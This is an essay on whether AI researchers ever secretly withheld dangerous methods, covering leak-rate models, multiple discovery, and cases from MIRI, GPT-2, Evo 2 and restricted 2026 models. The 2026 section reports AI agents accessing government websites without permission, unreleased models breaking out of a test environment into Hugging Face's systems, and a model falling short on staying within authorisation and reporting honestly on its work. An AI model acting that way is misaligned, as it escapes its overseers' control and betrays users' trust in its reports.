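|---|---|---|---|
| The NSA's PRISM internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ |
| The Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Unsound forensic science at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ |

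Grimes used the lowest rate to give conspirators the benefit of the doubt. At that rate, a secret kept by a thousand people has about an 8% chance of being exposed within twenty years. At the highest rate, the chance is about 99%. That range is too wide to show whether a thousand AI researchers would have kept quiet, and the rate Grimes preferred suggests that they probably would have. "Somebody would have talked" is therefore a weak objection to the suppression claim, at least when it rests on numbers like these.

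The model has other problems. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn’t Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* relays a critic's charge that a basic mathematical error undermines the whole model. The original paper did contain an error for groups that shrink over time. It showed the probability that a secret had already come out rising and then falling, which is impossible. Grimes (2016) fixed this in *Correction* about five weeks later, and the fix doesn't affect groups of constant size. The formula's yearly leak rate also can never exceed one, so a secret known to everybody on Earth would still have a 37% chance of surviving its first year. This limit makes almost no difference for a thousand people at the lowest rate.

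The leak rates are a bigger weakness. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that all three secrets came out, the same bias the LessWrong readers noticed. He cites the philosopher David Coady, who observed that nobody can give an example of a secret that people are still keeping, however many exist. This bias makes the estimated rates too high, but Grimes also counted whole workforces as if every employee knew the secret, which makes them too low. If only 300 of the NSA's 30,000 staff knew about PRISM, the true rate would be about a hundred times his figure. Nobody knows which error is larger. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, reused the lowest rate, so the later paper doesn't independently support it.

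Britain's wartime codebreakers show how well a large group can keep a secret. Around 9,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, their main centre, towards the end of the war, but the British public learned little about their success against Enigma until F. W. Winterbotham, a former intelligence officer, published a book about it in 1974. If all 9,000 had known the secret, it would have had about a 35% chance of surviving the 29 years after the war at the lowest leak rate, and less than a one in a billion chance at the highest. Most of the staff saw only a small part of the work, however, so far fewer people could have given away the whole secret.

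But the codebreakers had signed the Official Secrets Act and believed silence saved lives. AI researchers before 2012 mostly worked in universities, taught students, changed jobs and reported to funding agencies. A participant in the 2013 discussion pointed out that anyone who wanted to hide a result would usually have to persuade a whole research group and explain what had happened to the grant money.

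A leak about a method is also easier to check than a leak about a crime. Hagen gives examples of apparent confessions to assassination plots that changed few minds because outsiders couldn't tell whether to believe them. But someone who hears about a learning method can program it and see whether it works, so one indiscreet conversation at a conference might be enough to reveal it.

### Finding the same thing twice

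A researcher who tells nobody about a method doesn't risk a confidant leaking it, but somebody else may find the same method. Sociologists call this multiple discovery. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions made independently by two or more people. They thought an invention becomes almost inevitable once a culture has the necessary knowledge and a use for it.

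Robert Merton argued in 1961 that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science. He thought many discoveries seem to have a single discoverer only because other researchers gave up when they saw the result in print. If he was right, hiding a discovery is partly self-defeating, because rivals who would have stopped after reading the paper carry on until they find the same thing.

These lists have their own biases, because the people who compile them are looking for coincidences and sometimes treat loosely similar ideas as the same discovery. Some ideas probably depend on one unusual person. In the 2013 discussion, someone guessed that without Einstein, physicists might have needed another 15 to 25 years to find general relativity, but that someone else would soon have found the structure of DNA. That is only a guess, but it is reasonable to think that the delay varies a lot. The delay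 was short for backpropagation, the method that mattered most to AlexNet. At least five people or groups came up with some form of it between 1970 and 1986.

Suppose *n* groups find a dangerous method and each withholds it with probability *q*, whatever the others do. The probability that they all withhold it is qⁿ.

| Chance that each group withholds | 5 groups | 20 groups | 50 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
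| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 3% | Less than one in a million | Practically zero |

If five groups find the method and each is 90% likely to hide it, the method will probably stay hidden. With twenty groups that becomes unlikely, and with fifty it is nearly impossible. The suppression claim is therefore most plausible if very few people found the method.

But 0.9 is a very generous figure, because it means that nine in ten groups both recognised the danger and gave up the credit. The 2009 Asilomar panel was sceptical of the more extreme dangers, and most people with that view would have published. The history of backpropagation doesn't fit such a high figure either. If nine in ten of its discoverers had hidden it, there would have been about 45 others besides the five we know about, and those five would still have made the method public.

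### Did they decide independently?

The table assumes that each group decides independently, which is doubtful. Researchers read the same journals, train under the same professors and worry about the same things. Suppose there is an even chance that the field has a strong custom of secrecy, and that each group withholds the method with probability 0.99 if the custom exists and 0.81 if it doesn't. The average is still 0.9, but the chance that twenty groups all stay silent rises from 12% to about 42%. For fifty groups, it rises from 0.5% to about 30%.

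This helps the suppression claim, but the claim is now about a shared custom rather than many private decisions. A custom is much harder to hide than a discovery, because someone has to teach it to every new student in every country where people do the research. If AI researchers had such a custom, we would expect to find guidelines, arguments about where to draw the line, and complaints from people who broke the rules and lost friends over it. Biologists left all of these behind, whereas in AI we find Wiener, whose colleagues thought him an eccentric, and some LessWrong members trying to persuade one another to start such a custom.

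Groups might also each decide to hide a method without talking to each other, if its danger were obvious to anyone who found it. That could be true of a method for creating a plague, but it is much harder to believe about learning methods that looked weak on the computers of the time.

Someone who wanted to stop a line of research could also try to discredit it. Participants in the 2013 discussion considered faking results, sabotaging experiments and enthusiastically promoting a dead end. One of them doubted that discrediting a field would stop it and gave the example of cold fusion, which most scientists have treated as a joke since 1989. Decades later, it still attracted a few serious teams and a few million dollars. Neural network researchers also persisted when their subject was out of fashion.

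### The least cautious finder

Even people who agree that secrecy is sometimes right will disagree about particular cases. In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the resulting problem, which they called the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any one of several people can act alone in a way that affects everyone. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of the group want to keep it secret, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

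The curse doesn't require anybody to be reckless. Suppose that publishing a method would do one unit of net harm. Each finder tries to estimate the effect and makes an error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. The finders are right on average, and each has only about a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that publication would do good. With five finders, the chance that at least one of them publishes is:

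1 − 0.84⁵ ≈ 58%

With twenty finders, the chance that at least one publishes is about 97%, so the most optimistic finder effectively decides whether the method stays secret. Opinions among people who thought about dangerous AI before 2012 differed much more than in this example. I. J. Good and Ben Goertzel published their designs, while Yudkowsky withheld some of his ideas.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should often defer to the group, for example by following a majority vote. That works only if the finders know about one another. Someone who has found a dangerous method and kept it secret doesn't know who else has it, and can't ask other researchers to keep quiet without revealing that there is something to find. Szilard had to tell Joliot what he feared in order to ask him not to publish, and Joliot published anyway.

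The unilateralist's curse assumes that a single publication is enough to spread a method, but in AI it often wasn't, as Werbos found with backpropagation. A careless researcher might therefore have published a dangerous method without many others noticing, which gives the suppression claim some support. But the paper would still exist, and researchers have since searched the old literature very thoroughly, partly to win arguments about priority, so they would probably have found it.

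### Did the leading researchers fall silent?

Flerov could tell from the journals alone that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. We can look for a similar gap in the publications of the researchers best placed to find and hide a powerful neural network method before 2012.

Hinton's website lists papers of his for every year from 1984 to 2022, including 5 for 2006, 11 for 2007, 7 for 2008, 15 for 2009, 14 for 2010, 11 for 2011 and 12 for 2012. The numbering on his page in dblp, a database of computer science publications, implies that he published 57 journal articles and 115 conference papers before 2012, some of them in the 1980s or earlier.

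The subjects of Hinton's papers are better evidence against secrecy than their number, because he published methods that someone trying to hold back deep learning would have kept hidden. In 2006 he and his colleagues published a fast way to train networks with many layers. The same year he and Ruslan Salakhutdinov described in *Science* how to compress data with such networks, and his website offers the code with the article. From 2009 he and his students published a series of papers on using deep networks for speech recognition, where progress had levelled off. His chapter in a 2012 handbook is a practical guide to training the simple two-layer networks from which he built deeper ones.

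The other leading researchers also kept publishing. Yoshua Bengio and two colleagues explained in 1994 why networks have trouble learning connections across long stretches of time. Bengio published a neural network language model in 2003 and a long survey of deep learning in 2009. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM in 1997. In 2003 Schmidhuber also put online a description of a "Gödel machine", a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. This is among the AI ideas from that period likeliest to have alarmed a cautious researcher.

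Yann LeCun came closest to falling silent. He and his colleagues published a long account of their convolutional networks in 1998, and for the next few years he worked mainly on DjVu, a format for compressing scanned documents. This is weak evidence of secrecy, because he had already described the method in detail, his employer had split up, and few people wanted papers on neural networks at the time. He returned to the subject within a few years.

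These records make it very unlikely that the leading researchers agreed to stop publishing. They don't rule out that one of them withheld an idea, because someone who publishes a dozen papers a year could easily leave out another. The sample is also biased, because these four people are famous for carrying on and succeeding. It would miss a researcher who took fright and left the field before becoming well known.

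Some researchers in other fields have abandoned and concealed work they thought dangerous. The British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson gave up meteorology and destroyed unpublished research when he realised that the military wanted to use his work on the mixing of gases for poison gas. He then spent years studying the causes of war. A historian could look for similar cases in AI by listing everyone who presented at a neural network conference in 1990 and finding out why some of them left the field. Most will have left for ordinary reasons such as money, so the historian would also need to check why people left a harmless subject that was equally out of fashion.

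### Perhaps some other method is still hidden

A defender of the suppression claim could accept all of this and say that the hidden method was never deep learning. Somebody may have found something quite different and better before 2012 that is still secret. Nobody can disprove this, but it wouldn't explain why AI sped up after 2012, because the speedup came from methods that researchers had already published. At most, it would mean that AI could have advanced faster than it did, both before 2012 and since.

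Some findings would still be evidence of a hidden method. The best would be a dated document together with a program that runs on an old computer and does something no published method of the time could do. Since the 1990s, a careful discoverer could have prepared proof of the date by publishing a short digital fingerprint of the document, which would keep the contents secret but later prove that the document existed at that time. Unexplained performance would also be evidence, just as the odd strength of the DES S-boxes was a clue to differential cryptanalysis. Examples would be an anonymous entrant winning a contest by a margin nobody could explain, or a company selling a product well ahead of the published research.

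Rediscovery would be more ambiguous. If somebody published a method that could train a network as good as AlexNet on a 1998 desktop in a week, we would know that a much better method had been possible all along. That would make the fallback more plausible, but it wouldn't show that anybody had found the method earlier, let alone hidden it.

Continued failure to find such a method is evidence that none exists, though this evidence builds slowly. If researchers had a 10% chance of finding it in any given year after 2012, the chance of missing it for fourteen years would be 0.9¹⁴, or about 23%. That should cut the odds that a findable method exists to roughly a quarter of what they were. A defender of the secrecy theory could fairly reply that the success of deep learning has drawn nearly everyone away from the areas where the hidden method might be, so the yearly chance could be well below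 10%. But if thousands of well-funded people can't find a method, a lone researcher with a slow computer was unlikely to have found it before 2012.

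## What has been withheld from publication on safety grounds since 2012?

Since 2012, several AI groups have said publicly that they were withholding work because it might be dangerous. Most withheld trained models. A few withheld methods, the subject of the suppression claim, and those cases are harder to judge because outsiders have never seen the work.

### MIRI's closed research

The Singularity Institute kept some ideas private before 2012, and in November 2018, by then called MIRI, it made withholding results its default policy. Its executive director, Nate Soares (2018), wrote in *2018 update* that most results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because the release would help safety in a specific way.

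Part of the hidden work was an attempt to replace gradient descent, the standard way of training a neural network, in which a program repeatedly nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Soares wanted a method that was as widely useful but that people could understand well enough to control. If the attempt had succeeded, it would have produced the kind of method the suppression claim is about. But he admitted that MIRI's version was not close to being able to tell cat pictures from other pictures.

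He used two pieces of mathematics to explain why such work might be dangerous to publish. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so the user knows how large the rounding error can be. It makes a program more trustworthy but not faster, so publishing an idea like that would improve safety without speeding up AI. An idea like probability theory could speed up AI, because researchers relied heavily on the theory to develop programs that recognise cats, though it cannot recognise one by itself. MIRI could not tell in advance which of the two its own ideas would resemble, and thought it might take years to find out.

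Safety was only part of the motive. Soares thought that half-formed ideas were of little use to outsiders and that writing them up would slow the research. He also reported that MIRI's researchers shied away from ideas that might be dangerous, and that they thought more freely at closed retreats where everybody knew that nothing would be shared outside. He expected secrecy to make it harder for the institute to recruit, raise money and get criticism. He also expected that the longer it held a result, the more likely somebody else would waste time rediscovering it.

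MIRI had checked some of its work for danger before 2018. Soares quotes Anna Salamon, a board member, recalling that the group tried "paranoidly" to make sure that logical induction was safe to release. Logical induction is a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. She said the group had done something similar with timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's account of rational choice, which was even further from engineering. MIRI published both, and neither had any practical use in building AI. A researcher's fear that an idea is dangerous is therefore weak evidence that the idea is powerful. This weakens any argument for the suppression claim that relies on what worried people were hiding.

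Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios in 2018 that MIRI's policy would at least produce data about the consequences of such policies. The first results came in 2020, when Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He didn't know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million that year, nearly fourteen times the Singularity Institute's budget for 2009.

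This admission is fairly credible, since a charity has an incentive to tell its donors that things are going well. It is also evidence about how much a small secret group could have achieved before 2012. MIRI had more money and much faster computers than such a group would have had, as well as the whole published literature of deep learning, yet after three years its leaders had lost faith in their secret method. One failed project can't prove that no such method exists, and because most of the work is still unpublished, outsiders can't check whether a different team might have made it succeed.

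In a 2024 update, MIRI repeated its verdict on the withheld research and said it now put policy and public communication ahead of research, hoping governments would agree to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than people. Norbert Wiener had similarly turned towards publicity in the 1940s.

### Conjecture's rules

In July 2022, Conjecture, a London start-up that worked on AI safety, published its procedure for keeping ideas secret, the *Internal Infohazard Policy*. Yudkowsky and several other safety researchers had commented on it before publication. Under the policy, staff class each project as secret, private or public, which determines whether they may discuss it with named individuals, with particular groups or with anyone. Project leaders and a coordinator make most of these decisions. The policy gives little guidance on which ideas are dangerous or why.

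Some of Conjecture's founders came from EleutherAI, an open-source group whose volunteers built and released large language models. These founders had found it hard to handle hazardous ideas in a community that did everything in public, so Conjecture also decided not to release trained models by default. EleutherAI continued to release its models.

None of Conjecture's withheld methods seems to have become public since, so we can't tell whether anyone else found the same things. The company also wanted customers, and rules against discussing dangerous ideas also keep employees from sharing valuable ones. We do know that people who wanted secrecy used public websites to discuss how to organise it.

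### An appeal to stop publishing

In *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* (May 2024), Tamsin Leake asked other people to stop publishing too. Leake was co-founder and head of research at Orthogonal, a small group working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. She pointed out that far more people, with far more money, are trying to build very capable AI than to align it, so an idea useful to both groups will mostly help the larger one.

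Leake argued that even published ideas are public only to a degree. Researchers use only a fraction of what is in print, so drawing attention to a neglected idea can do as much harm as publishing a new one. The early neglect of backpropagation supports her argument. She had less to offer on how alignment researchers should work together. Because there was no private system for sharing such research, she suggested that people keep their ideas to themselves or, if that was too difficult, stop thinking about AI and do something else, such as play a video game.

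Most commenters disagreed with her. One replied that talented researchers can't do their best thinking in an atmosphere of paranoid secrecy. Others thought she overestimated how much a stray idea could help. They argued that ideas that make AI noticeably more capable are hard to find, and that other researchers tend to ignore untested ideas because there are too many to try. One commenter added that deep learning has a long history of brilliant ideas that proved useless and of successful ones that worked for reasons their inventors had misunderstood.

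These replies are a problem for the suppression claim as well as for Leake. If what matters is knowing which ideas work, a researcher who hides an untested idea deprives the field of very little. The researcher would have to test it properly to have something worth hiding, and before 2012 that would usually have meant sharing computers, funding and colleagues.

Some alignment researchers follow a more modest rule. If an idea might speed up AI, and anyone who builds AGI will have to discover it anyway, they wait for somebody else to publish it before discussing it freely. One researcher has written about doing this all the time without ever knowing whether each decision was right. This is good evidence that some researchers today silently withhold some methods for safety reasons. But they expect somebody else to publish before long, so they don't expect to stall the field.

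### Claims of private insight

Other people say they know something important about how to build AGI but cannot reveal it. Critics of MIRI complained that its secrecy looked to outsiders like doing nothing, and that anyone could get funding by claiming to have dangerous knowledge. One proposal was to give such researchers something like tenure based on their public work, but not to take any advice from them that relied on hidden work.

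A stricter answer is that outsiders should give the claim itself almost no weight. Many people in AI have said they hold such secrets, and their visible accomplishments, though sometimes impressive, fall far short of what someone close to AGI could presumably do. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 researchers really has such a secret, and that such a person is ten times as likely as anyone else to say so. Hearing the claim then raises the probability that a researcher has one from 0.01% to about 0.1%. Even a factor of ten is probably too high, because someone who wants to hide a method has a good reason not to mention it.

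A researcher who claims a private route to AGI could back up the claim without revealing the method by demonstrating what it does, letting a trusted evaluator examine it in confidence, or publishing something harmless that is impressive in the same way. Karnofsky suggested the last of these to Tallinn in 2011. Nobody who makes such a claim seems to have done any of them convincingly.

### Anthropic and the scaling secret

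Anthropic is a stronger case, because its researchers plainly had methods that worked. Former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021. In a March 2023 essay, the company said it generally did not publish research aimed at making AI more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. It had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022, but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company began offering Claude to the public in March 2023, when it judged that the chatbot was no longer so far ahead of other companies' releases.

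Anthropic did not announce in 2022 that it was holding back Claude, so for some months this came close to the silent withholding that the suppression claim requires. Little was secret, though, since the company's papers from that year described chatbots of the same general kind. The decision also delayed the public release of such a chatbot only briefly, since OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, roughly half a year after Anthropic had trained Claude.

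A safety motive is easier to believe for the decision to hold back Claude than for decisions not to publish capabilities research. Anthropic probably lost money and attention by holding back Claude, since OpenAI got most of the credit for introducing the public to chatbots. A company loses much less by not publishing capabilities research, which any business would want to keep from its rivals. The safety motive may be sincere there too, but outsiders can't distinguish it from the commercial one.

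Some people who worried about AI went further and thought that the belief behind Anthropic's work was itself worth keeping quiet. This belief, the scaling hypothesis, is that AI systems will keep improving if developers simply make them larger and train them on more data with more computation. Researchers at OpenAI, several of whom later founded Anthropic, made it precise in January 2020. They measured a language model's loss, which is a score for how badly it predicts the next piece of text, and found that it depended on the training compute *C* roughly as follows:

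loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computation cuts the loss by about 11%, and a thousand times as much cuts it by about 29%. These gains look small but are predictable, so a company can estimate how good a larger model will be before paying for it.

The argument for silence was that many well-funded laboratories did not yet believe in scaling, and anyone who persuaded them would add competitors to a dangerous race. On this view, even an impressive demonstration was unethical if it convinced more people, at least until ChatGPT made the case for scaling obvious. The argument has some merit, since large companies did put much more money into language models after ChatGPT.

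However, scaling was never secret in the ordinary sense. Speech researchers had openly discussed a similar pattern for training data in the 2000s. The future founders of Anthropic published the formula in 2020, and that May they and their colleagues published a paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights that was meant to demonstrate scaling. Other laboratories lacked confidence in scaling, and the surest way to give it to them was to train a very large model and show the results.

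The people known to have believed before 2012 that more computation would make AI powerful argued for it in public. The roboticist Hans Moravec had been writing since the 1970s that AI mostly lacked computing power, and he spent decades trying to persuade his colleagues. A defender of the suppression claim could still argue that someone in 1995 expected neural networks to become powerful with enough computation and kept quiet about it, without hiding any equations.

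### GPT-2 in four stages

Cases of withheld trained models are much better documented, and the first famous one was OpenAI's GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from about eight million web pages. It could continue a passage with several fairly coherent paragraphs. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI published a paper describing how the model worked but released only a small version. The company said it feared people would use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and produce spam and abuse in bulk. It planned to release larger versions in stages as it learned more about the risks.

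| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | What OpenAI said or did at that stage |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million weights | Withheld the full model, the training code and the collected text |
| May | 355 million weights | Shared larger versions privately with selected research partners |
| 20 August | 774 million weights | Reported having spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 |
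| 5 November | 1.5 billion weights | Released the full model, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse" |

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had trained a model the same size as the full GPT-2 and planned to release it. After talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere he changed his mind, because he didn't want to undermine the custom of releasing models cautiously. His copy was also weaker than the original. Leahy later co-founded EleutherAI, which releases its models openly, and Conjecture, an AI safety company that adopted a policy of keeping some of its research secret.

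Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two researchers at Brown University, built their own full-size model by collecting web pages according to OpenAI's description, adapting public code and using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They released it on 22 August, just over six months after OpenAI's announcement and about eleven weeks before OpenAI released the original. They argued that anyone with a similar budget could do the same, so withholding the model protected nobody. The case illustrates the unilateralist's curse, since Leahy's restraint did not prevent the release of a full-size model.

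OpenAI and its partners used the nine months to study misuse. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text that GPT-2 had written. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72, and the 355-million version 6.07. Most of the increase in credibility therefore came with the 774-million version, which was already public by August. A team at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for their ideologies. OpenAI also built a program that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI did not think this was good enough to rely on alone.

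The lack of known misuse does not prove that the danger was imaginary, because OpenAI had looked for only nine months and admitted that it could not know about every threat. But a language model of GPT-2's size was also clumsy, and a propagandist could probably get better work from a person. Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, and the timing looked suspicious because the company set up a profit-making arm the month after the announcement. I doubt that publicity was the main reason for the decision, since OpenAI carried out the release roughly as promised, but the decision made GPT-2 far more famous than the paper alone would have.

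### Biology models without the viruses

Some developers of biological models have taken a more selective approach, publishing the method and the trained model but excluding data from training that could have taught the model something dangerous. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released Evo 2 in February 2025. Evo 2 learns to predict the next letter of a genome, much as a language model predicts the next word, and it can help biologists guess which mutations are harmful. Before training it, the institute removed the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. The open version of ESM3, a protein model released the year before, was also trained on data from which viruses and toxins had been filtered out.

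The institute announced the omission and tested whether it worked. Evo 2 did poorly on the viruses left out of its training data, as the developers had hoped. Safety seems to have been their only motive, since the missing data made the model less useful and they charged nothing for it.

The safeguard was easy to weaken because anyone can download both the model and the missing genomes. By November 2025, about nine months after the release, another team had tested the safeguard by training Evo 2 further on sequences from about 110 viruses that infect people. This took only a small fraction of the original computation and restored some of the missing ability, including a slight skill at predicting which mutations would help the COVID-19 virus escape antibodies.

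### The restricted models of 2026

By 2026 the largest companies were holding back their best models. That spring Anthropic announced that it would not offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was too good at finding undiscovered flaws in software. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their own programs before attackers had a comparable model. According to KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns*, Anthropic released a version of Mythos to the public several months later.

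This is a better reason for delay than OpenAI had in 2019, because a software flaw stops being dangerous once someone fixes it, so even a few months can help a lot. Anthropic gave up short-term sales by withholding the model, but having a model too powerful to sell was also excellent advertising for a company about to go public.

OpenAI reached a similar point within about half a year. On 1 September 2026 it announced that GPT-6 Astra was the first of its models to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety rules. It released the model that month but trained the public version to refuse advanced hacking requests, and let only a small group use its full abilities. The comparison with Mythos is rough because the two companies test their models differently, but Anthropic's caution evidently did not prevent another company from soon developing a similar capability.

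Later that month, on 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what a user had authorised and for how it reported on its own work. It was better than earlier models at persisting with difficult tasks. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits, since a more persistent model is more likely to do something the user hasn't authorised.

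KBC reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release, while Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, called it a delay. Beaumont also notes that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after its agents accessed government websites without permission, and that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Safety was probably the main reason for holding back the model, but another embarrassing incident that week would have been very damaging. The safety problem was also partly an ordinary product defect, since customers have little use for an assistant that ignores its instructions.

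Google did much the same two days later. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for the time being and give only limited access. Three competitors had now restricted their best models on safety grounds within about six months of one another. The models and the worries differed, but the pattern resembles multiple discovery, because companies with similar methods and computers encountered similar dangers at about the same time.

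### What withholding a model cannot do

By late November some employees thought these restrictions might become permanent. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Some thought researchers would find a solution. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models, or feared executives would put profits first.

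Mills's sources were anonymous, and alarmed people are more likely than others to contact a reporter. But the companies did not dispute her general account. OpenAI told her that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company.

Anthropic's spokesperson also said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." In July 2026, OpenAI models that the public had never used had already broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Withholding a model can prevent misuse by strangers, but not accidents during training and testing.

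These cases also differ from the one the suppression claim describes because nearly every developer that held back a model announced the decision, and usually explained what the model could do. Rivals can learn from such an announcement that a capability exists and is worth pursuing, which is far more than Flerov could learn from the missing physics papers. The companies spoke up because they wanted credit for being careful and wanted their competitors to be careful too. MIRI, Conjecture and Leake also argued publicly for secrecy.

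Silent withholding may still be more common than this record shows. Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude in 2022 became widely known only because the company described it afterwards. But unreleased models have been hard to hide once they became powerful. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce hundreds of other proofs. The companies wanted people to see what their systems could do even while withholding them, and employees talked to a reporter despite the risk to their jobs and valuable shares.

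## What do publication practices in machine learning show?

Researchers who withheld work on safety grounds after 2012 were exceptions. Machine learning researchers usually post their papers online for free, often before a journal or conference has accepted them, and many also release their code. They had already begun campaigning for this openness before 2012, which would have been unlikely if secrecy had been an unspoken custom in the field.

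### Open by default

In 2001 forty members of the editorial board of *Machine Learning*, a leading journal, resigned in protest at its restrictions on access. They backed a new journal that was free to read online. In 2007 sixteen researchers, including Yann LeCun, published an appeal for colleagues to release their software, because too few did. In 2018 more than 3,000 people pledged not to write or review for a new subscription journal on machine intelligence from the publisher of *Nature*. These campaigns were about cost, access and checking one another's results, and the organisers made no exception for dangerous methods.

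Many people in the field want peer review to be open as well. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) reports a survey of about 2,400 researchers, most of whom had taken part in a large conference that posts its reviews online. Respondents supported openness but worried that people would judge a resubmitted paper by its earlier rejection.

Researchers share much less of the material behind their papers. *Towards an Understanding of Context Utilization in Code Intelligence* (2025) examined 146 papers on programs that write or analyse software. Code was available for 65, data for 57 and trained weights for only 15, while 75 had none of the three. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) found that 39% of papers on models trained on satellite images and similar data came without weights. About half of those had public code, but another group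 would have to repeat the training to get the model.

Danger probably doesn't explain most of these gaps. The code-intelligence survey suggests that earlier models were simple enough for other people to rebuild. Preparing files for others to use also takes time, and researchers get little credit for it.

### Asking authors about harm

The first prominent attempt to change these habits was *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report that 26 people from universities, campaign groups and OpenAI published in February 2018. They asked researchers to take the dual-use nature of their work seriously and to let possible misuse influence what they studied. They also suggested exploring prepublication review in especially risky areas and ways to share some results only with trusted organisations. They presented these as ideas for the field to investigate, not as existing customs.

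NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, went further in 2020 by requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, good and bad. Reviewers could also refer papers to ethics specialists. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They averaged 169 words, and the shortest were just "Not applicable".

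| Group of papers | Share that opted out of a statement |
|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 10% |
| Theory | 25% |
| Optimisation | 24% |
| Applications | 2% |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% |

The conference had told researchers doing very theoretical work that they could opt out, so the high opt-out rates in theory and optimisation do not prove carelessness. But a general method can serve many harmful purposes because it is not tied to one application, and the suppression claim is about results of this kind. Researchers were most willing to write about harm when they were working on a specific use and could picture who might get hurt.

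The statements tended to be positive. On average they contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", and twice as many synonyms of "strength" as of "limitation". Word counts are a crude measure, since a sentence can mention a negative effect only to deny it. Researchers also had little to gain by making their own work look dangerous to reviewers. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) reports, from a close reading of a sample of the statements, that researchers wrote about bias, privacy, jobs and the environment. These are real concerns, but they seldom give anyone a reason to hide a method.

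The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. The company described the method and discussed the dangers, but kept the trained model on its own computers. The field has tended to handle risk this way, by publishing the idea with a warning and restricting the product.

Ashurst and colleagues could study only accepted papers, so their data would not include anybody who decided against submitting. The conference rejected only a handful of papers on ethical grounds that year. In 2021 it replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist on which authors state whether they have discussed possible harms.

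Authors still fill in a version of this checklist. The guidance tells them to point out any direct path from their work to a harmful use, but says that much foundational research will have none. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) answered the question on positive and negative impacts by calling the work "a deep benchmark analysis", which describes the paper but names no effect on anybody. The paper's subject is fairly harmless and one answer proves little, but it illustrates how easily a checklist can become a formality.

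In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a body that brings together companies, universities and charities, consulted people across the field and issued six recommendations, none of which was to keep dangerous methods secret. It asked individual researchers to disclose more about their work and to make it normal to discuss its consequences. It asked heads of laboratories to consider those consequences earlier and to praise staff who noticed bad ones. It asked conferences and journals to add consequences to their peer review criteria and to set up a separate process for risky papers.

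The Partnership did describe ways to delay publication, such as releasing weaker versions first, setting a date in advance, or waiting until another group was about to publish something similar. It also explained why AI researchers find it hard to copy the practice in computer security, where someone who finds a flaw gives a private warning to the company that can fix it. A method for making convincing fake video exploits a weakness in human eyesight, which no company can repair. The researcher could warn people who build detectors for fakes, but anyone can claim to be building one.

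### What researchers say they want

In 2019 Baobao Zhang, a political scientist, and her colleagues surveyed people who had presented papers at NeurIPS or another leading conference the year before. About 17% of the people they contacted replied, 524 in all. More than four in five respondents thought that researchers should always share a high-level description of their methods, but only about one in five thought they should always share trained models. A clear majority also wanted institutions to check research for possible harms before publishing it.

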